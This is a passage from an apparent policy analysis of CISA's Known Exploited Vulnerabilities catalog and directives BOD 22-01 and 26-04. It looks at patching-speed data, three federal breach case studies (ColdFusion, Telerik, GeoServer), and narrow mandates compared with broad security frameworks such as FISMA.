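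No published study appears to have made the full comparison for the catalog. BOD 26-04 gives researchers a new chance to do so, because it shortens some deadlines for unlisted flaws and lengthens others. For a critical flaw on an internet-facing machine, agencies will have less time than before if attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control, and more time if neither is true. If deadlines drive repairs, agencies should fix the first kind faster and the second kind more slowly, while private firms should do neither. CISA should already have much of the data for this test. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a paper on what happens when finding flaws becomes cheap, approves of CISA requiring agencies to report on their machines under BOD 23-01 before tying the new deadlines to that information.

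Until someone does this work, it is reasonable to believe that the directives made federal repairs faster. Agencies did better than other organizations in Bitsight's data and improved more than the volunteers in CISA's data, and the two sets of measurements are largely independent. The size of the effect is unknown, and so is the share due to the catalog rather than the older deadlines.

### Slower repairs in 2025

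More recent data, mostly from private organizations, show repairs getting worse. The 2026 edition of the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, covers more than 13,000 organizations. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog flaws they had in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organization also had more catalog flaws to fix than in the previous year, when the median was 11.

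Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching. Tenable, another scanning company, also contributed, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a post by scaveza on Tenable's forum. Both companies would benefit if readers decided that manual patching had failed.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives a longer series, based on about a billion records from the company's scanners. Each record is one listed flaw on one machine. The shares in this table are measured from the day CISA listed the flaw, while the median is measured from the day the scanner found it and includes only completed repairs.

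| Year, from November to October | Records | Unfixed after 28 days | Unfixed after 364 days | Median repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 69 million | 44.6% | 18.0% | 11 days |
| 2022–23 | 121 million | 34.8% | 7.3% | 12 days |
| 2023–24 | 296 million | 27.0% | 5.1% | 9 days |
| 2024–25 | 527 million | 35.0% | 9.0% | 9 days |

Repairs got steadily faster for two years after the catalog's launch, as one would expect if organizations were learning to use it. They then slowed again, although the directive had not changed. The first year is a poor baseline because CISA was then adding large batches of older flaws. The data also contain no unlisted flaws, so they cannot show whether the catalog helped, since repairs of unlisted flaws may have slowed even more in 2025.

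In the last year of the series, organizations fixed 63.7 million instances, or 12 percent of the total, before CISA had added the flaw to the catalog. The listings cannot have caused those repairs, but a reader who compares the figures carelessly could credit the catalog with them.

Qualys found that organizations had closed 91 percent of the records from 2024–25 by the end of the period, while Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws. The difference probably comes from what each company counts. An organization that patches 95 of 100 affected machines has closed 95 percent of its records but has not fully fixed the flaw. If each machine had a 91 percent chance of being patched, independently of the others, an organization with a flaw on 14 machines would have only a 27 percent chance of patching them all.

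Bitsight's median of 174 days is much longer than the other two partly for the same reason. Bitsight counts an organization as vulnerable for as long as its scanners can find the flaw there. The machines it scans are also harder to patch. Qualys reports that organizations usually patch laptops and other user devices within two weeks, often automatically, but that the median for one flaw in Cisco network equipment was 232 days. Qualys also observes only organizations that pay for vulnerability scanning, while Bitsight scans everyone.

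### How the workload can outgrow repair capacity

In Qualys' data, the median repair took nine days in both of the last two years, but the share of flaws left unfixed after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 percent. This can happen when new flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them.

Suppose an organization can make 100 repairs a week and 90 new flaws arrive, counting each affected machine separately, so its staff can fix everything. The next year, the staff can make 20 percent more repairs, or 120 a week, but arrivals have grown by 60 percent to 144. The backlog grows by 24 flaws a week and reaches 1,248 after a year. If the staff always start with the newest flaws, they can complete each repair as quickly as before. The median time for completed repairs then does not change, because it excludes the flaws left unrepaired.

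Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. Qualys' records grew by 78 percent in a year, while the number closed grew by 68 percent, from 285 million to 480 million. The number still open at year's end more than quadrupled, from 10.7 million to 47.1 million.

Abbasi (2026) goes further in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, arguing on Qualys' behalf that no additional spending on staff, tools or process can close the gap. He cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for repairs that depend on human decisions. The best evidence for such a limit is that around 60 percent of listed flaws were still open a week after detection in all four years. Testing an update and waiting until a system can safely go offline take time, however many people are available.

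But a 68 percent increase in completed repairs is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on capacity. The growth in records is also an imperfect measure of workload, because Qualys attributes part of it to its scanners covering more of its customers' systems. Abbasi recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. Automated repair already works well for laptops, so extending it is reasonable, but the data do not show that it is the only thing that would help.

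Organizations also choose which flaws to spend their capacity on. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research by Kenna Security and Cyentia in which companies fixed an average of 15.5 percent of their open vulnerabilities in a month. That is far too slow to clear everything, but Cyentia found that the typical organization could have handled ten times as many new catalog entries. When an organization leaves a listed flaw open, its staff may have been busy fixing less dangerous ones. A compulsory deadline can correct this by moving staff to the listed flaws, but it cannot help an agency whose staff already work only on those.

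Agencies may be closer to that position now than they were in 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that Verizon's data ended before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and CISA has since been adding entries to the catalog about 45 percent faster. In response, BOD 26-04 lets agencies postpone most other repairs, many of them until an upgrade that, *After Cheap Discovery* observes, "may or may not arrive".

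Postponing a repair saves work only if the flaw stays out of the catalog until the upgrade. If CISA lists the flaw before then, the agency must fix every affected machine at short notice.

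## Federal breaches that the deadlines did not prevent

CISA has published detailed accounts of how attackers broke into unnamed civilian agencies through flaws in Adobe ColdFusion, Progress Telerik and GeoServer. A fix was available before each break-in, although one of the ColdFusion servers was too old to receive it.

| | ColdFusion | Telerik | GeoServer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14 March 2023 | Early 2020 | June 2024 |
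| Catalog listing | 15 March 2023 | November 2021 | 15 July 2024 |
| Deadline | 5 April 2023 at the latest | 3 May 2022 | After 24 July 2024 |
| Break-ins | 2 and 26 June 2023 | From August 2021 and from August 2022 | 11 and 24 July 2024 |
| Discovery | After security software raised alerts, on dates CISA did not publish | November 2022 to January 2023 | 31 July 2024 |

### ColdFusion: a missed deadline

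ColdFusion is a program for building and running web applications. The Hacker News (2023) reported that when Adobe released its updates in March 2023, it said attackers had already used the flaw in "very limited attacks". It also reported that CISA listed the flaw a day later. Even a three-week deadline, the longer of CISA's two usual periods, would have ended on 5 April.

Attackers broke into one of an agency's public web servers as early as 2 June and another as early as 26 June, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Adobe ColdFusion CVE-2023-26360 for Initial Access to Government Servers*. The first server ran an outdated release of ColdFusion 2021, which the agency could have updated. The second ran ColdFusion 2016, which Adobe no longer supported, so the agency could comply with BOD 22-01 only by replacing the software or taking the server off the network.

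The agency had about two months after the deadline to do either. CISA does not explain why the agency did neither, but both servers were in a "pre-production environment", where staff prepare systems before launch, and such machines are easy to neglect. The agency disconnected the 2016 server within 24 hours of an alert from Microsoft's security software, so it could probably have disconnected it in April.

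CISA found no evidence that the attackers stole data or reached other machines. They tried to copy out files containing password data, but security software detected and quarantined the files.

### Telerik: a scanner that missed the software

Telerik UI for ASP.NET AJAX is a set of ready-made components for websites. One agency's web server was running a version from 2013 with a flaw that the vendor, Progress Software, fixed in its first release of 2020. CISA included the flaw in the catalog at launch and gave agencies until 3 May 2022 to fix it and other older flaws.

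The agency's vulnerability scanner had the right test for this flaw but missed it because the software was in a folder the scanner did not usually check, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Progress Telerik Vulnerabilities in Multiple U.S. Government IIS Servers* (2023). The server would presumably have looked safe on CISA's federal dashboard too.

At least two groups exploited the flaw. One, probably a criminal gang called XE Group, was placing malicious files on the server by August 2021, before the catalog existed. The other began in August 2022. CISA classed it as an advanced persistent threat, a label for skilled and patient attackers who often work for governments. A patch installed by the deadline would have kept out the second group but not the first.

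The agency's antivirus logs recorded some of the malicious files in August 2021, about 15 months before investigators began to identify the breach. CISA saw no sign that the attackers had moved to other machines. The account they had taken over had too few permissions for some of their programs to run or write files.

In April 2023, attackers broke into a second agency through a different Telerik flaw. The agency was running a 2009 version of the software, although Progress had fixed the flaw in 2017 and attack code had been public since January 2018. The attackers cracked the software's encryption key and installed remote access tools on the same day.

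CISA advises comparing scan results with the programs actually running on each machine. That would help with misplaced software, but some flaws are harder to find. Beardsley cites Log4Shell and Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. Like Log4j, OpenSSL is built into many other products, and finding either flaw reliably requires a detailed inventory of each product's contents or monitoring software on the machine itself. He expects both flaws to persist for years, whatever deadlines the government sets.

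### GeoServer: attacks before the deadline

GeoServer is a free program for publishing maps and other geographic data. Its developers patched the flaw in June 2024, as Today's General Counsel's *CISA Issues Advisory on GeoServer Breach at Federal Agency* (2025) notes, and the flaw became public on 30 June. It allowed anyone to run code on a server without logging in. CISA later reconstructed the attack on a large agency:

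- **11 July:** Attackers broke into a public server running GeoServer.
- **15 July:** CISA added the flaw to the catalog. On the same day, the agency's security software detected one of the attackers' tools on the server, but nobody noticed the alert.
- **24 July:** The attackers used the same flaw to break into a second GeoServer machine.
- **31 July:** New alerts, this time from a database server, led the agency to the intrusion.

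The first break-in came four days before CISA listed the vulnerability, and CISA confirms that the second, on 24 July, fell within the period it had allowed for the repair. The agency could therefore have complied fully with BOD 22-01 and still suffered both break-ins.

Other weaknesses gave the attackers more time. One public web server had no security software to raise an alert. The agency had not tested its incident response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outside parties. CISA's investigators could not access the agency's central logs remotely and had to wait for an internal board's approval before installing their own monitoring tools.

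### Intruders who stay after the patch

Patching the first GeoServer machine on the day of the listing would not have ended this attack, because by 14 July the intruders were already running their tools on a separate web server.

Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because an attacker with a valid password no longer needs the flaw. For attacks on Ivanti appliances, CISA and the FBI advise treating any credentials stored on an affected device as compromised and searching the logs for intruders.

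Some malware also survives the repair, as FIRESTARTER did on Cisco firewalls. Another example is BRICKSTORM, which attackers install on network equipment and similar devices that cannot run ordinary security software. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, found that BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted an average of 393 days before discovery. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they have lost the record of how the attacker got in.

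### What an average of minus seven days means

The average "time to exploit", measured from a patch's release to the first attack, fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's researchers estimate that it fell to minus seven days in 2025, so attackers began using a flaw an average of a week before its patch was available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes that attacks now routinely start before the patch.

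This average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It measures the time between each flaw's patch and the first known attack on anyone, so it does not show when a typical victim was attacked.

It also combines two very different groups of flaws. Attackers use zero-days before a patch exists, and first use the rest, which the industry calls n-days, after the patch. Of 138 exploited flaws from 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Suppose that attackers first use seven flaws 19 days before the patch and three flaws 21 days after it:

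(7 × −19 + 3 × 21) ÷ 10 = −7 days

The average is minus seven, but organizations still have three weeks to patch three of the ten flaws before anyone attacks.

A few extreme cases can also shift the average a lot. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before it became public. In a set of 26 flaws, one such case would bring the average to minus seven days even if attackers first used the other 25 on the day of the patch.

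The true average may be even lower, because the date of the first attack is often secret or approximate. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* describes the 2023 figures as conservative for this reason. But part of the fall since 2018 may come from defenders getting better at detecting zero-days. The lower average does not mean that the number of zero-days has suddenly surged, since Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year it has seen over the last five years.

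### Why a patch still helps after the first attack

The ColdFusion flaw was already being exploited when Adobe released the patch, but attackers did not break into the agency until 80 days later. Patching would have protected both servers if the agency had also upgraded the older one to a supported version.

Attackers often keep using a zero-day after the patch, and new groups join them. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a SharePoint flaw before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterward. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using a flaw in SAP's business software only after SAP had patched it. A group that learns of a flaw after the patch can attack only organizations that have not yet installed it.

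For the n-days of 2023, first attacks most often came within a month of the patch, and nearly all came within six months. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public, and that it becomes less useful to them over time. Schneier quotes both points in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*.

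Qualys is much more pessimistic about patching. It compared the first attack with the average repair time for 52 prominent flaws in the catalog and found that attackers were faster for 46 of them (88 percent). But attackers had used 26 of these before disclosure and three more on the day itself, so patching could not have prevented the first attacks on most of the flaws. Organizations were slower than the attackers for 17 of the remaining 23 of the 52.

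That is still a poor result, but Qualys compared the first attack anywhere in the world with an average organization's repair time. By this measure, an organization that patches on day 20 is too late if another is attacked on day 5, even if it is never attacked itself.

### What the 2026 rules would have changed

The three-day deadlines in BOD 26-04 would have made the most difference in the GeoServer case. The flaw gave attackers control of a public server, so if CISA had judged that they could automate the exploit, the agency would have had three days to patch it even before CISA added it to the catalog. Counting from disclosure, the deadline would have been 3 July, eight days before the first break-in. Otherwise, it would have been 14 July, three days after the break-in.

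The listing on 15 July would then have required a patch and forensic triage by 18 July. The patch would have come in time to protect the second GeoServer machine. Triage would have had a good chance of finding the intruders almost two weeks before the agency did, because the missed alert was available to review.

Because the deadlines start when CISA lists a flaw, they depend on CISA acting quickly. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026). An agency given three days for the repair would typically finish eight days after publication. CISA took 15 days to list the GeoServer flaw, and by then the attackers had been in the breached agency's network for four days.

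The new rules would have helped much less in the other two cases. The table covers each kind of failure and includes an older requirement, removal from the network.

| Failure | Example | Shorter deadline | Forensic triage | Removal from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency misses the deadline | ColdFusion | Little help if the agency misses that one too | Finds nothing if the attack comes later | Works if the agency does it before the attack |
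| The scanner misses the software | Telerik | No help | The agency does not know to investigate | The agency does not know what to remove |
| The attack comes before the listing | First GeoServer server | Helps only if it also covers unlisted flaws | Can find the intruder afterward | Usually too late to prevent entry |
| The attack comes between listing and deadline | Second GeoServer server | Can prevent it | Can find intruders already on other machines | Can prevent it |
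| The intruder stays after the patch | BRICKSTORM | No help | May find the intruder | Isolates that device, but not others the intruder has reached |

Triage is a single check soon after the listing. If the ColdFusion agency had checked its servers in March 2023, it would probably have found nothing, because the attackers arrived in June. Network equipment is hard to check at any time. Mandiant notes that these devices store little data, so a quick investigation could miss an intruder and give the agency false confidence.

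### From faster repairs to fewer breaches

Even perfect patching would prevent only some breaches. Kutscher reports that 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with exploits. Others began with phone calls that tricked employees, or with access that another criminal group had already gained. The figure covers Mandiant's clients around the world, so the share at federal agencies may differ.

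Agencies could therefore repair flaws much faster and still suffer almost as many intrusions. If half of those exploits struck before a patch existed, and faster repair stopped half of the rest, intrusions would fall by 8 percent (0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5). The real effect could be smaller if attackers turned to other methods, or larger if agencies rely on old public-facing software more than Mandiant's clients do.

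The three federal cases cannot show whether the deadlines work, because prevented attacks usually leave no public record. If attackers had tried the ColdFusion flaw on 50 agencies and 49 had patched it, CISA might still have published the same account of one breach. CISA also chooses which breaches to write about, partly for the lessons they offer, so its advisories do not show how common each kind of failure is.

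As of December 2026, no public data series appears to link agencies' compliance with the catalog to how often attackers breach them. CISA could start one with the records it already has from agencies' scanners and its own investigations. For each breach, it would need to publish whether the attackers used a listed flaw, when they got in and whether the deadline had passed. It would also need the number of agencies that had the same flaw but were not breached.

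Such a series would need careful interpretation, because agencies differ in how well they detect intruders. The ColdFusion agency had security software that raised alerts, while the first Telerik agency did not discover its breach for more than a year. An agency that improved its monitoring could report more breaches even if fewer attackers got in.

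## Narrow mandates compared with broad security frameworks

The case for narrow mandates such as the KEV catalog has four premises:

- Attackers use only a few of the known vulnerabilities, so an agency can remove much of its risk by fixing those.
- The duty is clear, because an agency can look up what it has to fix and by when.
- Outsiders can check the result.
- The regulator can change the list as the threat changes.

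If all this is true, an hour spent on the catalog should improve security more than an hour spent on the policies and assessments that a broad framework requires. This also depends on the catalog work not taking time from something more useful, such as testing backups.

### How well the premises hold

Attackers use only between 1 and 4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, but those flaws account for only part of the risk. Attackers got in through exploits in about a third of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and the catalog omits most exploited flaws. A list of flaws can't prevent an employee from giving a password to a caller, whereas a broad framework can also cover training, passwords and backups.

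Agencies' duty to fix vulnerabilities in the catalog was clearest under BOD 22-01. Now they have to judge each machine's exposure before they know their deadline. Organizations can also fail to carry out a clear order, as in 2025, when some wrongly believed they had updated their Cisco firewalls.

Not everyone agrees that narrow duties are easier to check. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on security measures, quotes the researcher Tyler Moore, who wrote in 2010 that a process-based approach makes checking compliance easier for bank regulators. An inspector can indeed quickly confirm that a bank has a patching policy, but it is much harder to confirm that the policy works. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had policies in fiscal year 2025 but did not apply them consistently, according to its inspector general's report, *Fiscal Year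 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. FedScoop reports that the SBA fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas.

The catalog changes faster than a framework. CISA aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence of exploitation, whereas NIST took seven years, from 2013 to 2020, to replace one revision of its control list with the next. Similarly, Congress set new requirements for supply chain security in December 2018, but inspectors did not count the subject toward agencies' overall ratings until 2022. However, a framework can expand to cover a whole new subject, while the catalog can only add more software flaws.

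### Directives from the same issuer

DHS's directives offer the closest comparison because one department issued them all to the same agencies. In GAO's 2020 audit, agencies fixed 69 percent of critical internet-facing flaws within 30 days, and at least 83 percent of their domains met each email and web requirement. Results were much worse under BOD 18-02, which required broad assessments of the most important systems. Agencies fixed 18 percent of the serious weaknesses within 30 days, and DHS completed about half the assessments it was supposed to do.

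This gap is only suggestive evidence for narrow mandates. The audit counted flaws under one order, domains under another and weaknesses under the third. Only 7 percent of agencies complied fully with the email and web order, so by that measure it would look like a failure. DHS's backlog of assessments came from its own shortage of resources, so it is not evidence of how agencies respond to broad duties. The orders also required different work, and DHS told GAO that fixing problems such as poorly separated networks and susceptibility to phishing can require long-term planning, training and new equipment.

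The other two directives in the audit, on Kaspersky software and network devices, fit the pattern less well. Both were narrow, and DHS did not verify compliance with either, yet agencies removed the software within months and took about two years to secure the devices. Across the five directives, the difficulty of the work explains compliance at least as well as the form of the order does.

The Kaspersky result also suggests that agencies may obey a narrow order without outside checks, although few of the agencies GAO sampled had anything to remove. Agencies were also under pressure from Congress, whose ban on Kaspersky products became law on 12 December 2017, the day before the directive's deadline to begin removal.

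### Inspectors' ratings under FISMA

The main evidence on FISMA, the broad framework that covers the same agencies, comes from yearly evaluations by inspectors general. Their joint council, CIGIE, combined four years of results in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024).

Inspectors score each part of an agency's program from 1 to 5. At level 2, the agency has written a policy but does not apply it consistently. At level 3, it applies the policy consistently, and at level 4, it also measures how well the policy works. OMB treats level 4 as effective, though an inspector can justify a different threshold for a particular agency.

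About 60 percent of roughly 85 agencies had effective programs in each of the four years. Large agencies did worse, with inspectors rating only 8 of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). "Flaw remediation", which includes patching, was among the ten lowest-rated metrics in both 2021 and 2023.

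More recent audits of individual agencies describe similar problems. FedScoop reports that auditors found the Department of Veterans Affairs deficient in vulnerability management and several other areas in fiscal year 2025, although the department disputed the findings.

These ratings cannot show whether FISMA works, because there is no comparable group of agencies outside it. They also depend on how inspectors combine the scores. Until 2022, the most common score in a subject became its rating. In CIGIE's example, an agency that scored 4 on four questions and 2 on three was rated 4, or "effective". Since 2023 inspectors have used averages, and the same scores now average 3.1.

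GAO also found that unclear guidance led inspectors to apply the criteria inconsistently, and that labeling whole programs "effective" or "not effective" hid differences between agencies. Agencies and inspectors have asked for metrics, and GAO says these should be tied to performance goals and account for risk and staffing.

Even a perfectly consistent rating would describe only an agency's program, and a good program might still fail to stop attacks. Incident counts don't reliably show whether programs stop attacks either, because they also depend on how many incidents agencies detect. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023, up from 29,319 the year before, while the share of effective programs barely changed. But agencies had also become better at detecting incidents, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report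 says* (2024). The 2018 figure was 31,107, so the longer trend is nearly flat.

The ratings support a more limited criticism of frameworks. After years of annual evaluations, the average agency was still at level 3, and many large agencies had programs that their own inspectors considered ineffective.

### Which security measures reduce harm

Research on private organizations comes closer to measuring harm. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that linked security measures at real organizations to outcomes such as insurance claims or infected machines. They extracted 128 results and looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top, because the studies were too different to combine into one estimate.

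Reducing the "attack surface" (the ways attackers can get in) came first, for example by closing unused network connections. Fast patching came second. Customers of the cyber insurer Coalition with an unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to file a claim, and those running software that its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Woods and Seymour both worked for Coalition, but Coalition's results on patching agree with those of several other companies.

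The insurance broker Marsh asked organizations which measures they used and compared the answers with their claims. Each ratio below is the probability of a claim among organizations without the measure divided by the probability among those with it.

| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening (secure settings and fewer exposed services) | 5.58 |
| Control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 |
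| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication ranks last here, although a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. One explanation is that organizations introduce it unevenly and leave some accounts unprotected. An organization can therefore truthfully tell an inspector that it uses multi-factor authentication and still be easy to break into.

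Some of these ratios probably reflect good management in general. In another study, 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore encrypted files, so the organizations that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

Woods and Seymour conclude that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend on how well an organization implements them. This is a good argument against an order to "use multi-factor authentication" that an agency can satisfy just by answering yes. It is weaker against the catalog, which requires agencies to remove a particular flaw from every affected machine. Woods and Seymour praise the catalog for helping organizations focus on the flaws that matter, and they criticize blanket rules to patch everything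 within a set number of days. But they treat the catalog as a source of information, and their review does not compare organizations that must follow it with those that may ignore it.

They also warn of a "searchlight effect", meaning that researchers study what they can easily measure. Much of the evidence comes from scans of internet-facing machines, which show missing patches much better than the quality of staff training or incident plans. A regulator that wants a requirement it can check will tend to choose from the same easily measured practices. The evidence may therefore favor narrow mandates partly because the benefits of other security work are harder to measure.

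### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a broader list of basic protections. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. The government requires certification for some of its contracts.

In 2019, Jose Such and colleagues tested the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme on four invented companies with typical networks. Of 200 real vulnerabilities drawn at random, 137 could affect at least one company, and the scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated all but two of those (98.5 percent). Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below this. The study assumed that companies install patches on time, which they often do not, and attackers choose the flaws that suit them instead of picking at random.

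The UK government says that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. But companies that seek certification probably already take security more seriously, much like the ransomware victims who used multi-factor authentication. A fairer test would follow companies that got certified only because a contract required it, and compare the change in their claims with the change at similar companies that never needed a certificate.

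A survey of Israeli companies found a smaller effect for a similar set of measures. Of the companies that had taken six easy precautions, including keeping systems up to date and avoiding unsupported software, 42 percent reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80 percent of the others. These figures are self-reported, and a company with poor monitoring may not know it was attacked.

Cyber Essentials is a broad program made up partly of narrow duties. It prescribes concrete protections and requires companies to install updates for serious flaws within 14 days. Even if the whole 92 percent were due to the scheme, that would not show that process frameworks work.

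### When to decide what the law requires

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave a court to settle it afterward. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

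Suppose CISA spends 40 hours investigating a flaw and listing it, and each agency then spends 2 hours reading the entry and planning a response. Without the listing, each agency would need 10 hours to decide for itself how urgent the flaw was. For *n* agencies:

- Cost with a rule = 40 + 2*n* hours
- Cost with a standard = 10*n* hours

The rule and the standard take the same number of hours when five agencies run the software. With 100 agencies, the rule takes 240 hours and the standard takes 1,000. With only one, the rule takes 42 hours and the standard takes 10.

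The same reasoning explains how CISA divided the work in BOD 26-04. CISA determines once whether attackers can automate an exploit, since the answer is the same for everyone, but leaves agencies to determine whether a machine is exposed to the internet, since that varies by machine. Kaplow also pointed out that rules can be complex. The 2026 table is a more complicated rule than the single due date it replaced, but CISA still settles most of its content in advance.

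Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) adds a third option to requiring a particular technology or requiring a result. A regulator can require an organization to plan how it will control its own risks. They argue that planning duties make the most sense when organizations differ a lot and the regulator cannot easily measure results. Food safety is one of their examples, since a fish processor and a juice factory have different hazards and an inspector cannot test every product.

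A narrow mandate suits a listed flaw, such as a faulty version of a Cisco firewall, because the flaw is dangerous at every agency and anyone with access can read the version number. A duty to plan is a much better fit for the weaknesses that DHS looked for under BOD 18-02. One agency had to redesign part of its network, a repair that nobody could have written into a list for all agencies. However, an agency that has to plan may produce good paperwork and little else, as a level 2 rating under FISMA can indicate.

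### Whether listed flaws crowd out other work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) bears on the assumption that time spent on the catalog is not taken from more valuable work. An employer often wants several jobs done but can measure only some of them. If all the jobs compete for the same hours, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect what the tests leave out. In some cases the employer does better with weak rewards for every job.

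Imagine a security team with 100 hours, split evenly between patching listed flaws and testing backups. Assume that the benefit of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first hours help most. If scorecards for patching push the team to an 80–20 split, the benefits change as follows:

| | Patching | Backups | Total | Total if patching is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
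| 50 hours each | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 hours patching, 20 on backups | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 22.4 |

If patching listed flaws is as valuable as the work it displaces, shifting effort to patching improves patching by 26 percent but makes overall security worse, and CISA's dashboard would show only the improvement. If patching is twice as valuable, the same shift is worthwhile. The argument over crowding out is therefore largely about how much more patching a listed flaw matters than the work it displaces.

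DHS has created a poor incentive of this kind before. Its original target under BOD 18-02 was for agencies to fix 45 percent of serious weaknesses within 30 days. An agency could raise its score by starting with weaknesses that were quick to fix, but it got no credit toward the target for starting a year-long redesign.

Average scores in CIGIE's ratings rose for 18 of the 20 core metrics between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. This is some indirect evidence that the catalog, introduced in November 2021, did not take a lot of effort from other security work. Of the other two metrics, one barely changed and the other, detecting and analyzing incidents, fell by 6 percent. The catalog could have caused that decline if the same people investigate alerts and install patches, but a single decline among 20 metrics could have many causes.

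Patching did not improve relative to the other subjects either. Flaw remediation ranked seventh from the bottom of the 20 core metrics in 2021, second from the bottom in 2022 and seventh from the bottom again in 2023. This is evidence against the catalog severely crowding out other work, but that work may still have improved more slowly than it would have without the catalog.

Cyentia found unused capacity, so staff may also have had time to spare in those years. Since then the catalog has grown faster and repair backlogs have risen, so crowding out is more likely now than in 2023. BOD 26-04 makes some crowding out official policy by letting many repairs wait for an upgrade, but does not give agencies a way to decide between patching and work such as backups or training.

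Inspectors' data could provide a better test. Some agencies run much more of the software in the catalog than others do. If those agencies' scores for training and backup plans fell behind the scores of agencies with few listed flaws after 2021, that would be good evidence of crowding out.

### Inventories and the case for using both

Defenders of frameworks can reply that the two approaches depend on each other. An agency cannot fix a listed flaw in software it does not know it has, as the first Telerik breach showed. CISA calls the catalog a "great starting point" that should not be the only factor in a vulnerability program, and it strongly recommends that organizations keep an up-to-date inventory. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, when work on one job makes another easier, rewarding the first can increase work on both. Time spent on an inventory helps staff patch flaws, investigate break-ins,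 and find machines that need backups.

CISA issued BOD 23-01 in October 2022, 11 months after it launched the catalog. Like a framework, the directive regulates a process, requiring agencies to search for machines and flaws but not to fix what they find. It also leaves room for choice, since an agency can find machines by scanning, watching network traffic or querying logs. But it sets fixed intervals for the searches, and CISA can use the data it receives to check whether agencies meet them.

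Inspectors were already scoring inventories under FISMA before BOD 23-01 took effect in fiscal year 2023. In 2021, many of the lowest ratings were for risk management, which includes inventories. In fiscal year 2023, metrics for inventories and asset management were among the ten highest rated. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that a checkable order helped agencies do something long expected under the framework. Inspectors used 57 metrics in 2021 and only 40 in 2023, so the rankings cover different sets, and GAO still found agencies with faulty inventories in 2025.

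Flaw remediation, which includes patching, still ranked near the bottom even though inventories had improved. An organization can know where a vulnerable server is but still lack the staff to fix it or a safe time to switch it off.

The management duties in BOD 22-01 and its successor also combine the two approaches. SecurityWeek notes that BOD 26-04 requires agencies to give CISA copies of their vulnerability management policies on request. Each of these requirements supports a specific repair, though they resemble the paperwork that critics of frameworks complain about.

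Frameworks can also extend a narrow order to organizations that CISA cannot command, as FedRAMP did when it brought forward its rules for cloud providers to match BOD 26-04. Without an existing certification program, agencies would have had to negotiate the new deadlines contract by contract.

### Where each approach does better

The theory and the federal record point to much the same conditions.

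| | A narrow mandate does better when | A framework does better when |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Many organizations have the same one | Each organization has its own |
| Knowledge | A central body can identify the danger sooner or more cheaply | The organization understands its risks better than the regulator does |
| The remedy | A known fix works almost everywhere | The fix requires redesign, training or new equipment |
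| Checking | An outsider can see whether the organization has made the fix | Someone has to judge the quality of the work |
| The danger | Attackers are already using it | Nobody has identified it yet |

Most entries in the catalog meet all the conditions for a narrow mandate, while the weaknesses in high-value systems meet few of them. Some problems fall in between, such as the network devices of 2016, which were easy to name but slow to replace. In such a case, a regulator could name the devices, order agencies to isolate the most dangerous ones immediately, and set separate dates for buying and installing replacements.

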